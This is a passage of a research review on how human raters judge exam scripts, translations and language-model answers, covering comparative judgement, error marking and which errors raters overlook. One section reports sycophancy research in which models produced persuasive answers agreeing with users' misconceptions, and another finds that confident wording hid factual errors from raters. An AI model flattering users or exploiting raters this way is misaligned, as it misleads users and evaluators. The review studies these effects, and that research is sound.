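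The judges' working methods suggest that missed errors do not fully explain the effect. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, analysed the same observations and found that nine of the ten judges assessed every question or nearly every one. Seven consulted the mark scheme, and three added up marks, although they were told not to re-mark the scripts. Judges this careful should catch many wrong answers, though being observed may have made them more thorough than usual. The three who added up marks had little reason to prefer a wrong answer to a blank, so the effect may be larger among judges who go by overall impression.

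A further experiment could distinguish between the explanations by putting a red cross beside every wrong answer before the judges see the scripts. The preference for complete scripts should disappear if it arises because judges miss errors, but remain if they are rewarding effort or partial knowledge. Replacing some of the wrong answers with irrelevant sentences would then show whether effort or partial knowledge matters, since an irrelevant sentence fills the space but reveals no knowledge.

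Neither study asked a second group of examiners to mark both versions of each script. Under the mark scheme, both versions deserve the same total, but a real marker might overlook an error or be generous to a plausible wrong answer. The experiments therefore show that blanks influence comparisons, but not that marking avoids the problem. Evidence on whether handwriting affects marking is mixed. Chambers and Cunningham cite two studies of British exams, from 1983 and 1998, that found no effect on grades, and other research in which neat writing earned higher grades.

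Exams are also unusual in treating a blank and a wrong answer as equally bad. A student who writes that the daily limit for paracetamol is twelve tablets gets the same zero as one who writes nothing, but a patient would be safer with no answer than with that one. A preference for wrong answers over blanks therefore does more harm outside exams.

Comparative judgement may also be at a disadvantage on papers like these. Jones and Davies recommend it for work that needs a subjective overall judgement, such as essays, and consider it unhelpful when objective scoring is possible. Both experiments used papers with many short questions, where a blank is easy to see. When an essay omits an important argument, there is no blank to show that it is missing.

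### How well comparisons agree with marks

Despite these effects, comparisons usually put scripts in much the same order as marking does. The correlation between comparison scores and marks was 0.95 in Bramley's study and 0.92 for the 40 randomly chosen scripts in Chambers and Cunningham's.

Results for writing vary more. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* reviews studies that compared comparative judgement (CJ) with rubric scores. Correlations were 0.90 or higher in a series of school essay studies, about 0.66 for argumentative essays by American high school students, and only 0.51 for 35 pieces by learners of English. The paper's own tests used two sets of about 50 longer essays by learners of fairly similar standard, and again produced reliable scales.

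Even a correlation of 0.92 allows large errors on individual scripts. The marks of those 40 physical education scripts ran from 11 to 50, with one script at each mark. Predicting each script's mark from its comparison score would typically be off by about 4.5 marks, nearly as much as the estimated effect of blanks. The method could therefore rank a whole year group well while consistently giving too low a rank to students who leave blanks.

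Advocates of comparative judgement also point to its reliability. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites a review of 16 exercises with reliability figures between 0.73 and 0.99, higher than essay marking with a rubric typically achieves. This is partly because differences in judges' strictness cancel out, and partly because many people read each script, whereas in marking usually only one or two do. Extra readings would make marking more reliable too, so a fair test would give both methods the same examiner time.

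A single comparison is fast, but the method needs many of them. Kelly and colleagues describe a study of students' reports on a chemistry experiment in which a comparison took 33 seconds and marking a report took 51. At ten comparisons per report, 100 reports would take about nine hours to compare and an hour and a half to mark once. Another study, of primary school writing, reported an average of 3 minutes 15 seconds per comparison for the faster half of its sample and estimated that marking a script would take 15 to 20 minutes. Again at ten comparisons per script, 100 scripts would take 54 hours to compare and 25 to 33 hours to mark once. Jones and Davies emphasise savings at an earlier stage, because nobody has to write and test a rubric or train people to use it.

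*Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* cites a study of argumentative writing in which 93.5% of judges' comments on their decisions concerned relevant qualities, chiefly argument and organisation. But judges may leave out reasons they know are improper. Their comments also don't reveal errors they missed, since a judge who overlooked a false claim in a well-organised essay would truthfully write "well organised".

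### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

The usual measure, scale separation reliability, compares the spread of the scores with their standard errors:

Reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 logits and typical standard errors of 0.9, reliability is (4 − 0.81)/4, or about 0.80. This figure rises when the scores are more spread out, whether or not the scripts really differ that much.

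This causes trouble when the software chooses pairs adaptively, using the results so far to pair scripts with similar scores because close contests give more information. If the judges tossed coins, the first round would still divide the scripts into winners and losers. If the system then compared winners only with winners and losers only with losers, every comparison between the two groups would have gone the same way. The model would place the groups far apart, although only luck separated them, and the wide spread would look like high reliability. Real systems mix the groups more, and real judges don't toss coins, but the same process can exaggerate small differences. Jones and Davies therefore recommend choosing pairs at random.

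They also prefer a different check, split-halves reliability. The organiser randomly divides the judges into two groups, calculates a separate scale for each, and measures how well the scales agree, repeating this about 100 times to get a typical figure. Chance patterns in one group's choices generally don't recur in the other's, so this check is harder to pass. Jones and Davies have sometimes found scale separation reliability above 0.7, the usual minimum, when split-halves reliability was below it.

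### Why agreement does not show that judges caught the errors

Split-halves reliability still measures only whether judges agree. If nearly all the judges miss the same error, both halves of the panel will miss it, and their two scales will match.

Suppose scores vary for three reasons: real quality, the judges' shared liking for fluent prose, and random noise. If these are independent and have variances of 6, 3 and 1, reliability is (6 + 3)/10 = 0.9. But quality accounts for only 60% of the variation in scores, so the correlation between scores and quality is √0.6, or about 0.77. Adding judges would reduce the noise and push reliability towards 1, but the correlation with quality could not rise above √(6/9), or about 0.82. Marking with a rubric has the same weakness if all the markers overlook the same mistakes.

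In Bramley's experiment, reliability was 0.98, yet scripts with blanks tended to rank below versions that had earned the same marks. In the physical education study, the judges generally agreed on the scripts where blanks made the most difference, so the high agreement partly reflected a shared dislike of blanks.

Reliability also depends on what the judges know. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, collected 175 written explanations of proof from mathematicians and undergraduates. Mathematicians compared the explanations and produced a usable scale. Chambers and Cunningham report that educated non-mathematicians did the same task but failed to produce a reliable scale, and that their scores correlated only modestly with the experts'. Reliability was low because these judges had no shared basis for their choices. If they had all preferred longer or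 more confident explanations, they might have agreed very well despite their lack of expertise.

A study of the chemistry reports mentioned above shows how that can happen. When judging the reports, students favoured factual recall and teachers favoured scientific explanation. Reliability was 0.893 for the students and 0.874 for the teachers, so it gave no reason to prefer the teachers' scale. Still, judges do not always need formal expertise. Kelly and colleagues also cite a study of untrained pupils aged 12 to 15 whose results correlated well with those of experts.

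Consistent judges can also reach the wrong answer as a group. In *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement*, experienced examiners compared scripts from different years so that researchers could estimate which year's paper was harder. Although the judges were generally consistent enough, the result was close to a statistical estimate only in mathematics, not in science. The paper suggests that the content of the science exams or the particular judges may explain the discrepancy.

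Attempts to improve agreement can remove the judges who catch errors. Organisers sometimes look for "misfits", judges whose choices differ unusually often from the model's predictions, and discard their comparisons. Some misfits are careless, but if nine laypeople prefer fluent answers with wrong doses and one pharmacist rejects them, the pharmacist will look like the misfit. Discarding the pharmacist's choices will make the scale more reliable but worse. Jones and Davies rarely find misfit statistics informative and advise against reporting them, although other researchers use them.

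To find out whether judges catch errors, organisers need evidence from outside the comparisons. Davies and colleagues coded the features of each explanation of proof and tested which ones predicted its score. An organiser could do the same with flaws by having experts list the factual errors in a sample of scripts, then checking whether scripts with more errors score lower than equally well-written scripts with fewer. Jones and Davies note that many platforms let judges write a comment on each comparison. If judges never mention the errors that the experts found, they may well have missed them.

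## Annotation experiments that put the same texts through several formats

Song and colleagues had the same professional translators judge the same texts in three formats. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, and chose between two without marking anything. The examination experiments, by contrast, altered the scripts and used only one way of judging them.

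The texts were passages from news stories, 377 of them translated from Chinese into English and 104 from English into German. Each passage had nine or ten translations, nearly all by machine, and the team put translations of similar quality together to form five pairs. Three translators judged each translation, the same three in every format.

| Measure | Languages | Marking one translation | Marking two side by side | Choosing between two |
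|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between translators | Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement between translators | English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Shared error marked in both translations | Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared error marked in both translations | English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties | Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties | English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
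| Time per translation, against marking one | Both | – | About 20% more | About 60% less |

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. To calculate it, they converted each translator's marks or choice into a win for one translation, a win for the other, or a tie. Agreement was low in every format, probably partly because the paired translations were so close in quality. It was highest when translators marked errors with both translations in view. Choosing the better translation without marking errors produced barely more agreement than marking one translation at a time, at least in German.

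Song and colleagues suggest that choosing the better translation is harder than it looks, because the translator has to weigh accuracy against style mentally. In error marking, the translator lists the faults and a formula weighs them.

The largest effect was on errors that both translations shared. When translators saw the two translations separately and marked a wrong word in one, they marked the same word in the other only 27% of the time in Chinese–English. Otherwise they penalised only one translation, which created a false difference in quality. If two paracetamol answers both allowed twelve tablets, a rater grading them separately might take points off only one. This probably helps to explain why marking one translation at a time produced so few ties.

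Consistency also rose between translations that were never on screen together, from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% in English–German, so seeing the two versions together doesn't explain all of the improvement. Song and colleagues think side-by-side work may have sharpened the translators' standards generally, but another year of practice could have done the same. If practice also helped with the translations shown together, seeing both versions accounts for only about half of the gain (21 of 41 points in Chinese–English and 16 of 34 in English–German).

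The consistency measure also ignores any error that a translator missed in both versions. A rater who overlooked the same overdose in two answers would not get a lower consistency score.

### Fewer marks but more major errors

Error counts are more direct evidence of whether a second text helps people find flaws. In these schemes, an accuracy error is a departure from the meaning of the original, such as a mistranslation or an omission. Such errors are often hidden because the English can still read well.

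| Errors marked | One translation at a time | Two side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, all | 13,275 | 9,779 |
| Chinese–English, minor | 10,545 | 6,277 |
| Chinese–English, major | 2,730 | 3,502 |
| Chinese–English, major accuracy errors | 2,120 | 3,027 |
| English–German, all | 9,977 | 9,457 |
| English–German, major | 2,518 | 2,344 |
| English–German, major accuracy errors | 1,652 | 1,695 |

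In Chinese–English, the translators marked 43% more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations side by side, although they made 26% fewer marks overall. The second translation may have drawn their attention to serious errors and away from quibbles. Song and colleagues checked 50 passages from the system with the largest increase in accuracy errors and found many errors that the translators had not marked when they saw that translation alone.

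Another possible explanation is that the translators' habits changed between 2023, when they marked single translations, and 2024, when they marked pairs. The number of minor style errors they marked in Chinese–English fell from 3,678 to 1,572, a drop large enough to raise this possibility.

The translators also relabelled errors. Of the Chinese–English errors they marked both times, they moved 724 into the accuracy category and 133 out of it. The net gain of 591 is larger than the total increase of 517 in accuracy errors, major and minor combined. Category changes cannot explain the increase of 772 in major errors of all kinds, but the translators may have upgraded some errors from minor to major without noticing any new ones.

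The Chinese–English figures also cover only 220 of the 377 passages. One translator marked far more errors than the others in the side-by-side format, so the team dropped every passage that person had worked on. In English–German, the number of major accuracy errors hardly changed. Song and colleagues suggest that accuracy is less of a challenge between related languages. The evidence that seeing a second text helps annotators find serious errors is therefore promising for Chinese–English but weak for English–German.

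### A test without the gap in time

*Contrastive ESA* avoids the problem of different years. Professional translators marked errors in ten Japanese translations (nine by machine) of the same 97 English passages and scored each translation from 0 to 100. They saw one, two, three or four translations on screen at a time, with these conditions in random order. The average scores below are simple means over the ten translations.

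| Versions on screen | Time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Typical gap between two raters' scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 1.9 | 20.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 1.3 | 19.0 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 1.5 | 17.0 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 1.6 | 19.0 | 76.8 |

The translators worked faster and agreed with each other slightly more when they saw more than one version, and the paper recommends showing three. But they also marked fewer errors, which does not support the paper's opening diagram, where errors go undetected when a rater sees a single translation. The translators may have stopped marking trivial or imaginary faults, or they may have hurried and missed real ones. As in the detection experiments, distinguishing between these explanations would require texts with known errors and some with none.

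Scores were also higher when translations were shown side by side. The weakest system's average rose the most, from 58.0 when its translations were shown alone to 64.5 when three versions were shown together, while the strongest system's rose from 80.4 to 83.2. Hsee and Leclerc likewise found that poor products looked better when shown together, though good products looked worse. The quality of the neighbouring translations mattered little, as a stronger one on the same screen lowered a translation's score by only about half a point on average.

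Instructions mattered at least as much as the number of versions shown at once. In a smaller test with different translators, everyone saw one version at a time, but some of the work came with clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with labelled steps. With these additions, translators marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8, and the typical gap between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4.

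### Seeing two texts and having to choose

Song and colleagues' three formats make it possible to separate the effect of a second text from the effect of the question. They measured how often two formats gave the same verdict on the same pair of passages, averaged over both languages:

| What changed between the formats | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| One translation in view or two, with error marking both times | 63% |
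| Error marking or choice, with two translations in view both times | 63% |
| Both the number in view and the question | 55% |

Some of this disagreement is ordinary inconsistency, but how much is unknown because nobody repeated the same format to see how often a translator would change their mind. The top row also spans the gap between 2023 and 2024. Still, changing both things changed the verdicts more than changing either one.

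Adding a second translation raised agreement and made the error marks more consistent, but annotation took about 20% longer. Removing the error marking and asking annotators only to choose the better translation cut the time by two thirds, but lowered agreement slightly for Chinese–English and substantially for English–German. In this experiment, the greater reliability of comparison therefore came mostly from seeing two texts, while the time savings came from not having to mark errors.

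A plain choice may be good enough for ranking whole systems. All three formats put the better system first in nine of the ten pairs, and in the tenth, the preference shown by the choices was too small to distinguish from chance. Song and colleagues think choices are worse at detecting subtle differences, but their results are mixed. In one Chinese–English pair, choices separated the two systems clearly while neither kind of marking did. In the English–German pair where the formats disagreed, marking showed a difference that the choices did not.

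### How translation evaluation came to mark errors

WMT's organisers have changed format several times since 2006, when raters scored translations for meaning and fluency on five-point scales. From 2008 to 2016, raters ranked several translations at a time, because researchers hoped this would improve agreement. In 2013, Yvette Graham and colleagues reported that raters judged more consistently on a scale from 1 to 100 than on a five-point one. From 2017, the official method was to score each translation from 0 to 100.

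As machine translation improved, those scores began to produce odd results. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professionals rejudge translations from the 2020 campaign. Some used a scale from 0 to 6, and others marked every error, up to five per passage, with its category and severity. Crowd workers also used the 0-to-6 scale. The table shows where the human translations ranked among all the translations each group judged, usually ten.

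| Human translation | WMT's scores, 0 to 100 | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English–German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English–German, paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese–English, A | Not scored | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese–English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

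WMT's crowd workers had ranked a professional's Chinese–English translation below every machine translation. When professionals marked errors, both human translations scored better than all the machine translations. The English–German scores, which came from a mix of researchers and translators, had been less wrong and already ranked one human translation first.

The change of raters explains much of the reversal. Professionals who gave a simple score from 0 to 6, without marking errors, also put every human translation first, but crowd workers using the same scale did not. WMT's Chinese–English raters also compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese original, so they could easily have penalised a correct translation for being worded differently.

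Linguists produced the English–German paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. It came last in WMT's scores. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters favour literal translations because these are easier to check. They add that having to point to each error discourages raters from marking down a translation merely because it is unusual.

Error marking showed the differences between systems more clearly. Two Chinese–English systems were only 0.04 points apart when the professionals rated them on a 0-to-6 scale, but 0.29 points apart when the professionals marked errors, though the two scales are not directly comparable. For individual passages, the two methods' rankings correlated at only about 0.5. The methods could therefore rank the same two flawed translations differently, even when their overall rankings of systems were nearly identical.

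Nearly all the translations in this study had flaws, including the best ones. Freitag and colleagues deducted five points for most major errors and one for most minor ones. The better Chinese–English human translation lost 3.4 points per passage on average, mostly for major errors, and the best machine translation lost 5.0. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave a good balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. That reason is statistical, so a medical grader would need a different one for deciding how to weigh an overdose against a misspelling.

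Error marking did not remove differences in strictness either. Six translators with similar workloads marked the Chinese–English texts, and the most lenient deducted 3.5 points per passage while the strictest deducted 6.3.

WMT began to use expert error marking in 2021. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 professionals used Error Span Annotation, a simpler scheme without error categories, for most language pairs and the fuller Multidimensional Quality Metrics for two. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. Expert error marking evidently favoured human translations in 2020 because they were better than the machine translations of the time, not because it favours human work as such.

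WMT uses the side-by-side annotations from the 2026 campaign as the standard for testing automatic evaluation. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the released data, split almost evenly between major and minor. Translation researchers have gone back to showing raters several translations together, as they did until 2016, but raters now mark errors and score each translation instead of ranking them.

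*Beyond Prompts* describes a further variant, RATE, which has five severity levels and scores accuracy and fluency separately. With a similar format, a rater who knew the right dose could record that paracetamol answer A is accurate but clumsy and that B is fluent but wrong.

### When grades and choices disagree

Human grades and choices disagreed on 58% of pairs in Bansal and colleagues' 2023 study, a much larger apparent effect of format. Crowd workers judged 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time, with four people for each judgement. But 13 people graded single answers and a different 13 chose between two, so the raters changed along with the presentation and the question.

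The table shows the combined verdicts of three raters in each format. Its figures imply disagreement on 59% of pairs, slightly more than the 58% in the paper's text.

| Grades | Chose answer 1 | Called them equal | Chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 higher | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Equal | 12.4% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Answer 2 higher | 6.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

Only 14% of pairs were reversals, in which one answer had the higher grade but the other was chosen in the pairwise comparison. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer about two thirds of the time.

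Whether that is a lot of disagreement depends on how well people agree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choices with the majority of three others. They gave one point for a match and half a point when only one side had called a tie, which put agreement at 62.7%. By the same rule, agreement between the grades and choices in the table is 63.1%.

Changing the format may still have had some effect, because the table compares the combined verdicts of three people with those of three others, and combined verdicts should agree better than one person agrees with a group. But unrelated verdicts with the same shares of wins and ties would score about 56% by this rule, so none of these raters agreed much better than chance. Most of the 58% is probably noise among people judging answers of similar quality. In line with this, the grades were closer on average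 when the formats picked opposite winners (1.28 points apart) than when they picked the same one (1.58 points).

In a third format, Bansal and colleagues had people grade both answers while seeing them together. These grades also disagreed with the separate grades on 58% of pairs, even though nobody had to choose the better answer. The researchers take this as evidence that people attend to different qualities when they see a pair. The disagreement could equally come from the same noise, since they do not report how often two sets of separate grades would disagree with each other.

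The paper's summary goes further and says that people favoured accuracy when choosing between answers but gave higher grades to denser ones. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from raters' written explanations for only 50 pairs. The paper prints a handful of these explanations, and one of them supports the opposite conclusion.

In that example, both answers were flawed. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". One answer was short, had no blank and gave away the solution. The other was a denser, rambling story about an orange, and it broke more of the rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the story, one of them because the short answer was "kind of boring in comparison". The graders listed the broken rules and gave the story a 2 and the short answer a 4.

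The researchers' counts don't support a general preference for density either, at least if density means length or variety of words. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and people's grades did not rise with length. The contrast between accuracy and density is best treated as a hypothesis. To learn which kinds of error people overlook or punish, researchers need experiments with known errors planted in the answers.

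The judging format affected which of two systems looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on choices and another on grades, both supplied by a language model, and used each to pick the best of 64 drafts. When people judged the results by choosing, the system trained on choices gained 11.2 percentage points over picking a draft at random, and the one trained on grades gained 5.3. When people gave grades instead, the system trained on choices lost its large lead. The gains were then 4.3 and 5.0, which are too close to show that the system trained on grades was better.

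### Experts who both graded and compared

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the study of experts' aesthetic judgements mentioned earlier, avoids the problem of different raters by having each expert both grade paintings from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. The 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. They used both formats for five qualities, including brush technique and composition.

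Choices gave more consistent rankings than grades. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for grades, and choices were more consistent in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. Each expert graded a painting once for each quality but compared it with about 24 others, so the choices contained far more information. The researchers report that choices were still more consistent when both methods used the same number of judgements. The coarse scale may still have made the grades less consistent, since nobody can rank 50 paintings with five grades without many ties.

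The paintings study shows that the same experts can agree more when they choose between items than when they grade them. These experts were judging taste, however, so their higher agreement is not evidence that comparison catches errors. Song and colleagues' translators agreed most when they marked errors side by side, a format the paintings study did not include.

An older experiment suggests that people also think pairwise comparisons reflect their tastes better than absolute ratings do. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 600 crowd workers judge ten popular paintings with stars, with any numbers they liked, and by comparing every pair. Each worker then saw the three rankings without labels. Among those with a clear favourite, 243 preferred the ranking from their comparisons, 107 the one from their stars and 98 the one from their numbers. However, the comparisons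 took 45 judgements, while the other methods took ten each.

In the study of Chinese paintings, pairwise choices still needed absolute grades to fix the level of the scale. The researchers used paintings whose grades the experts closely agreed on as anchors, then converted the choices into scores by two statistical methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with the anchors and 0.28 points without them.

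## Error studies: which mistakes human raters notice and which they punish

A rater who gives a high grade to a false answer may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and thought it unimportant. The grade is the same either way, so researchers separate the two cases by having one group of people list an answer's errors and another group grade it, or by planting errors and counting the ones people catch.

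### Which errors lower a grade

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were existing reference texts. One set of crowd workers, the checkers, looked for ten kinds of error in each text, with instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. Other crowd workers, the graders, scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

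| Kind of error | What checkers looked for | Average share of texts marked |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False statements | 6.0% |
| Inconsistency | Misrepresenting information in the request | 5.7% |
| Relevance | Going off topic | 5.2% |
| Repetition | Repeating items or phrases | 2.8% |
| Formatting | Ignoring the requested format or length | 2.6% |
| Refusal | Declining a reasonable request | 1.9% |
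| Contradiction | Disagreeing with itself | 1.6% |
| Fluency | Spelling or grammar mistakes | 1.1% |
| Scope | Posing as a person or offering impossible actions | 0.7% |
| Harm | Unsafe or offensive content | 0.3% |

The researchers then used Lasso, a regression method that sets very small effects to zero, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the average grade when the others stayed the same. Six kinds of error lowered the grade. Refusals lowered it the most, and false statements and misrepresentations lowered it much less. The four kinds with no estimated effect were also the rarest, so the results don't show how graders treat harmful or misspelt text. Lasso shrinks the effects of rare errors more, yet refusals had the largest effect despite being only a third as common as false statements, so rarity doesn't explain the ranking of the other six.

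Graders may have missed the false statements or forgiven them. But the checkers' marks were less reliable for factual errors than for refusals, with agreement of 0.64 and 0.94 respectively, where 1 is perfect. Random mistakes in the marks would make the regression underestimate how much graders penalized factual errors, so the regression alone can't show that graders forgive falsehoods.

Checkers also graded each text after marking its errors, and their grades followed almost every kind of error more closely than the graders' did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning the checklist made people give those errors more weight. Some checkers may just have chosen grades to match the errors they had marked.

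An overall impression of a text can also influence which errors people mark in it. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a text with one that answered a different request. Raters correctly ranked the mismatched text lower more than 97% of the time. But checkers also marked it more often for false statements and self-contradiction, which have nothing to do with the request. Someone who dislikes an answer may therefore report errors it doesn't contain, even in a format designed to record errors one by one.

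### Confident wording and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write in different styles. One instruction was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. New groups of crowd workers marked errors and graded 1,500 texts. The researchers checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

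| Style | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in confident texts, although the researchers found errors in about a quarter of them. The last column only roughly estimates detection rates, because some of the crowd's marks may have been false alarms and the researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style. Still, a gap between 9% and 57% is hard to explain by chance alone.

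The crowd workers' pay helps explain why they missed so much despite being told to look things up. They earned £0.60 for checking two texts for seven kinds of error, and typical earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes on each pair. Hurried raters can use a cautious phrase such as "I'm not certain, but the limit may be twelve tablets" to decide what to check, but paracetamol answer B states the same limit flatly, without any such hint.

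Confident texts also got better grades. Ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether sounding assured raises the grade or good answers simply sound more assured. When they told models to be confident, grades rose only slightly, which suggests that tone accounts for a small part of the correlation. Texts from models told to be cautious got the worst grades, but that instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and graders dislike refusals.

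All the raters in these experiments saw two texts at once but scored each separately, because earlier work had found that this arrangement produced the best agreement. Raters giving absolute grades therefore missed hidden errors even with a second answer in view. Nobody chose between the texts or graded one alone, so the experiments can't show whether raters would have missed more or fewer errors if they had been choosing.

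### False answers against short or ungrammatical ones

Wu and Aji's experiment comes closer to testing a flawed pair, because it compared misspelt but correct answers with well-spelt false ones. They created six kinds of answer to each question: correct, three levels of factual error, correct with spelling mistakes, and correct with grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The 377 crowd workers had to wait 20 seconds before judging each pair, and every pair appeared in both orders.

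The table gives the expected score of a 100-word answer with several major factual errors against answers whose facts are all correct. The scores are calculated from the Elo ratings, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Factually correct opponent | Crowd workers | Raters with master's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words, well written | 41% | 17% |
| 100 words, spelling mistakes | 48% | 20% |
| 100 words, grammatical mistakes | 51% | 22% |
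| 50 words, well written | 58% | 31% |
| 50 words, spelling mistakes | 62% | 37% |
| 50 words, grammatical mistakes | 65% | 55% |

Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while filling it with major factual errors lowered it by 66. Among raters with master's degrees, the drops were 133 points for brevity and 270 for the errors. These raters would still slightly favour the long false answer over a short, ungrammatical but correct one. Their figures are less certain because they made only 200 comparisons.

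Major errors in this experiment were often absurd, like the ten cups of coffee a day. The results for "minor" errors are closer to the paracetamol example, because Wu and Aji used that label mainly for invented names and wrong numbers, and would have counted twelve tablets instead of eight as minor. By the crowd workers' ratings, a 100-word answer with one minor error has an expected score of about 55% against a correct answer with spelling mistakes. The more educated raters rated the two almost equally. They had no special training in the subjects of the questions, and a wrong number is hard for a non-specialist to notice.

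The crowd workers hardly distinguished between any of the answers, so it would be an exaggeration to say they preferred false ones. Their ratings imply that the best of the twelve types would score only 73% against the worst, and their choices agreed with those of the more educated raters only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They did favour longer answers, enough to put a long false answer ahead of a short true one.

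Wu and Aji thought that a single verdict might hide what raters knew, so they also had people compare the answers separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language. This didn't help crowd workers. Their accuracy ratings were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors, a narrower gap than in their overall ratings of 970 and 937. The more educated raters' accuracy ratings were close to their overall ratings, which suggests that they had already put accuracy first. Separate questions did improve the factual judgements of the language model GPT-4, so the format can help a judge who has noticed an error but given it too little weight.

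Both groups of people also had trouble recognising spelling and grammatical mistakes when asked about language, so the flaws Wu and Aji meant to be visible were apparently less visible than they had assumed. The experiment therefore tests visible against hidden flaws less well than its design suggests, though it gives stronger evidence of how little some paid raters read.

### Choosing a convincing wrong answer

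Programmers who can run the code should be harder to fool. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave 12 programmers pairs of answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A person had written one answer in each pair and ChatGPT the other, and both had the same formatting. The programmers could search the web and test code, but could not look up the original question or ask ChatGPT. Each got through about five pairs in 20 minutes, for a total of 56.

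Raters preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time, so they chose a wrong ChatGPT answer in roughly a quarter of all comparisons. Of the 517 ChatGPT answers that the researchers labelled, 52% contained incorrect information, so the 77% doesn't mean that being wrong made an answer more attractive.

The programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven blamed the clear, thorough explanations, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but with only 12 participants they would probably have detected only a strong one. Ten participants said that correctness was a main reason for their preferences, so most of the wrong choices probably came from failing to spot errors rather than from indifference to them.

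Four programmers said they had compared the two answers to see which made more sense. A second answer is supposed to make this comparison possible, but most participants did not mention making it. The answers also had few visible flaws. Only 2% of ChatGPT's coding errors were syntax errors, which a computer would reject at once. Nearly half were logic errors, which can leave a program that runs but does the wrong thing.

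Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made false answers as persuasive as they could. They compiled 266 common misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one. A model wrote 4,096 answers agreeing with the user on each misconception, and the researchers kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. Five crowd workers without internet access then chose between this answer and a truthful one that explained the mistake.

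The workers usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. They were judging on behalf of someone else, so they had no belief to defend. Their mistakes suggest that they couldn't always tell a good argument from a bad one. The truthful answers in this test were detailed and well written, so we can infer little about how a correct but clumsy answer would have done.

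Sharma and colleagues also found signs, in a large collection of real preferences, that people reward agreement for its own sake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections and narrows that conclusion. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the effect varied with the subject and how the judgements were collected, and it was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

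### Which planted errors people catch now

The answers in these 2023 experiments came from models that are now far out of date, so the error rates don't apply to current systems. People's ability to notice a given error is less likely to have changed, and later experiments with planted errors make it possible to check this.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers attributed to an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. They caught 82% of errors with wrong digits, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category in the table, and only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count.

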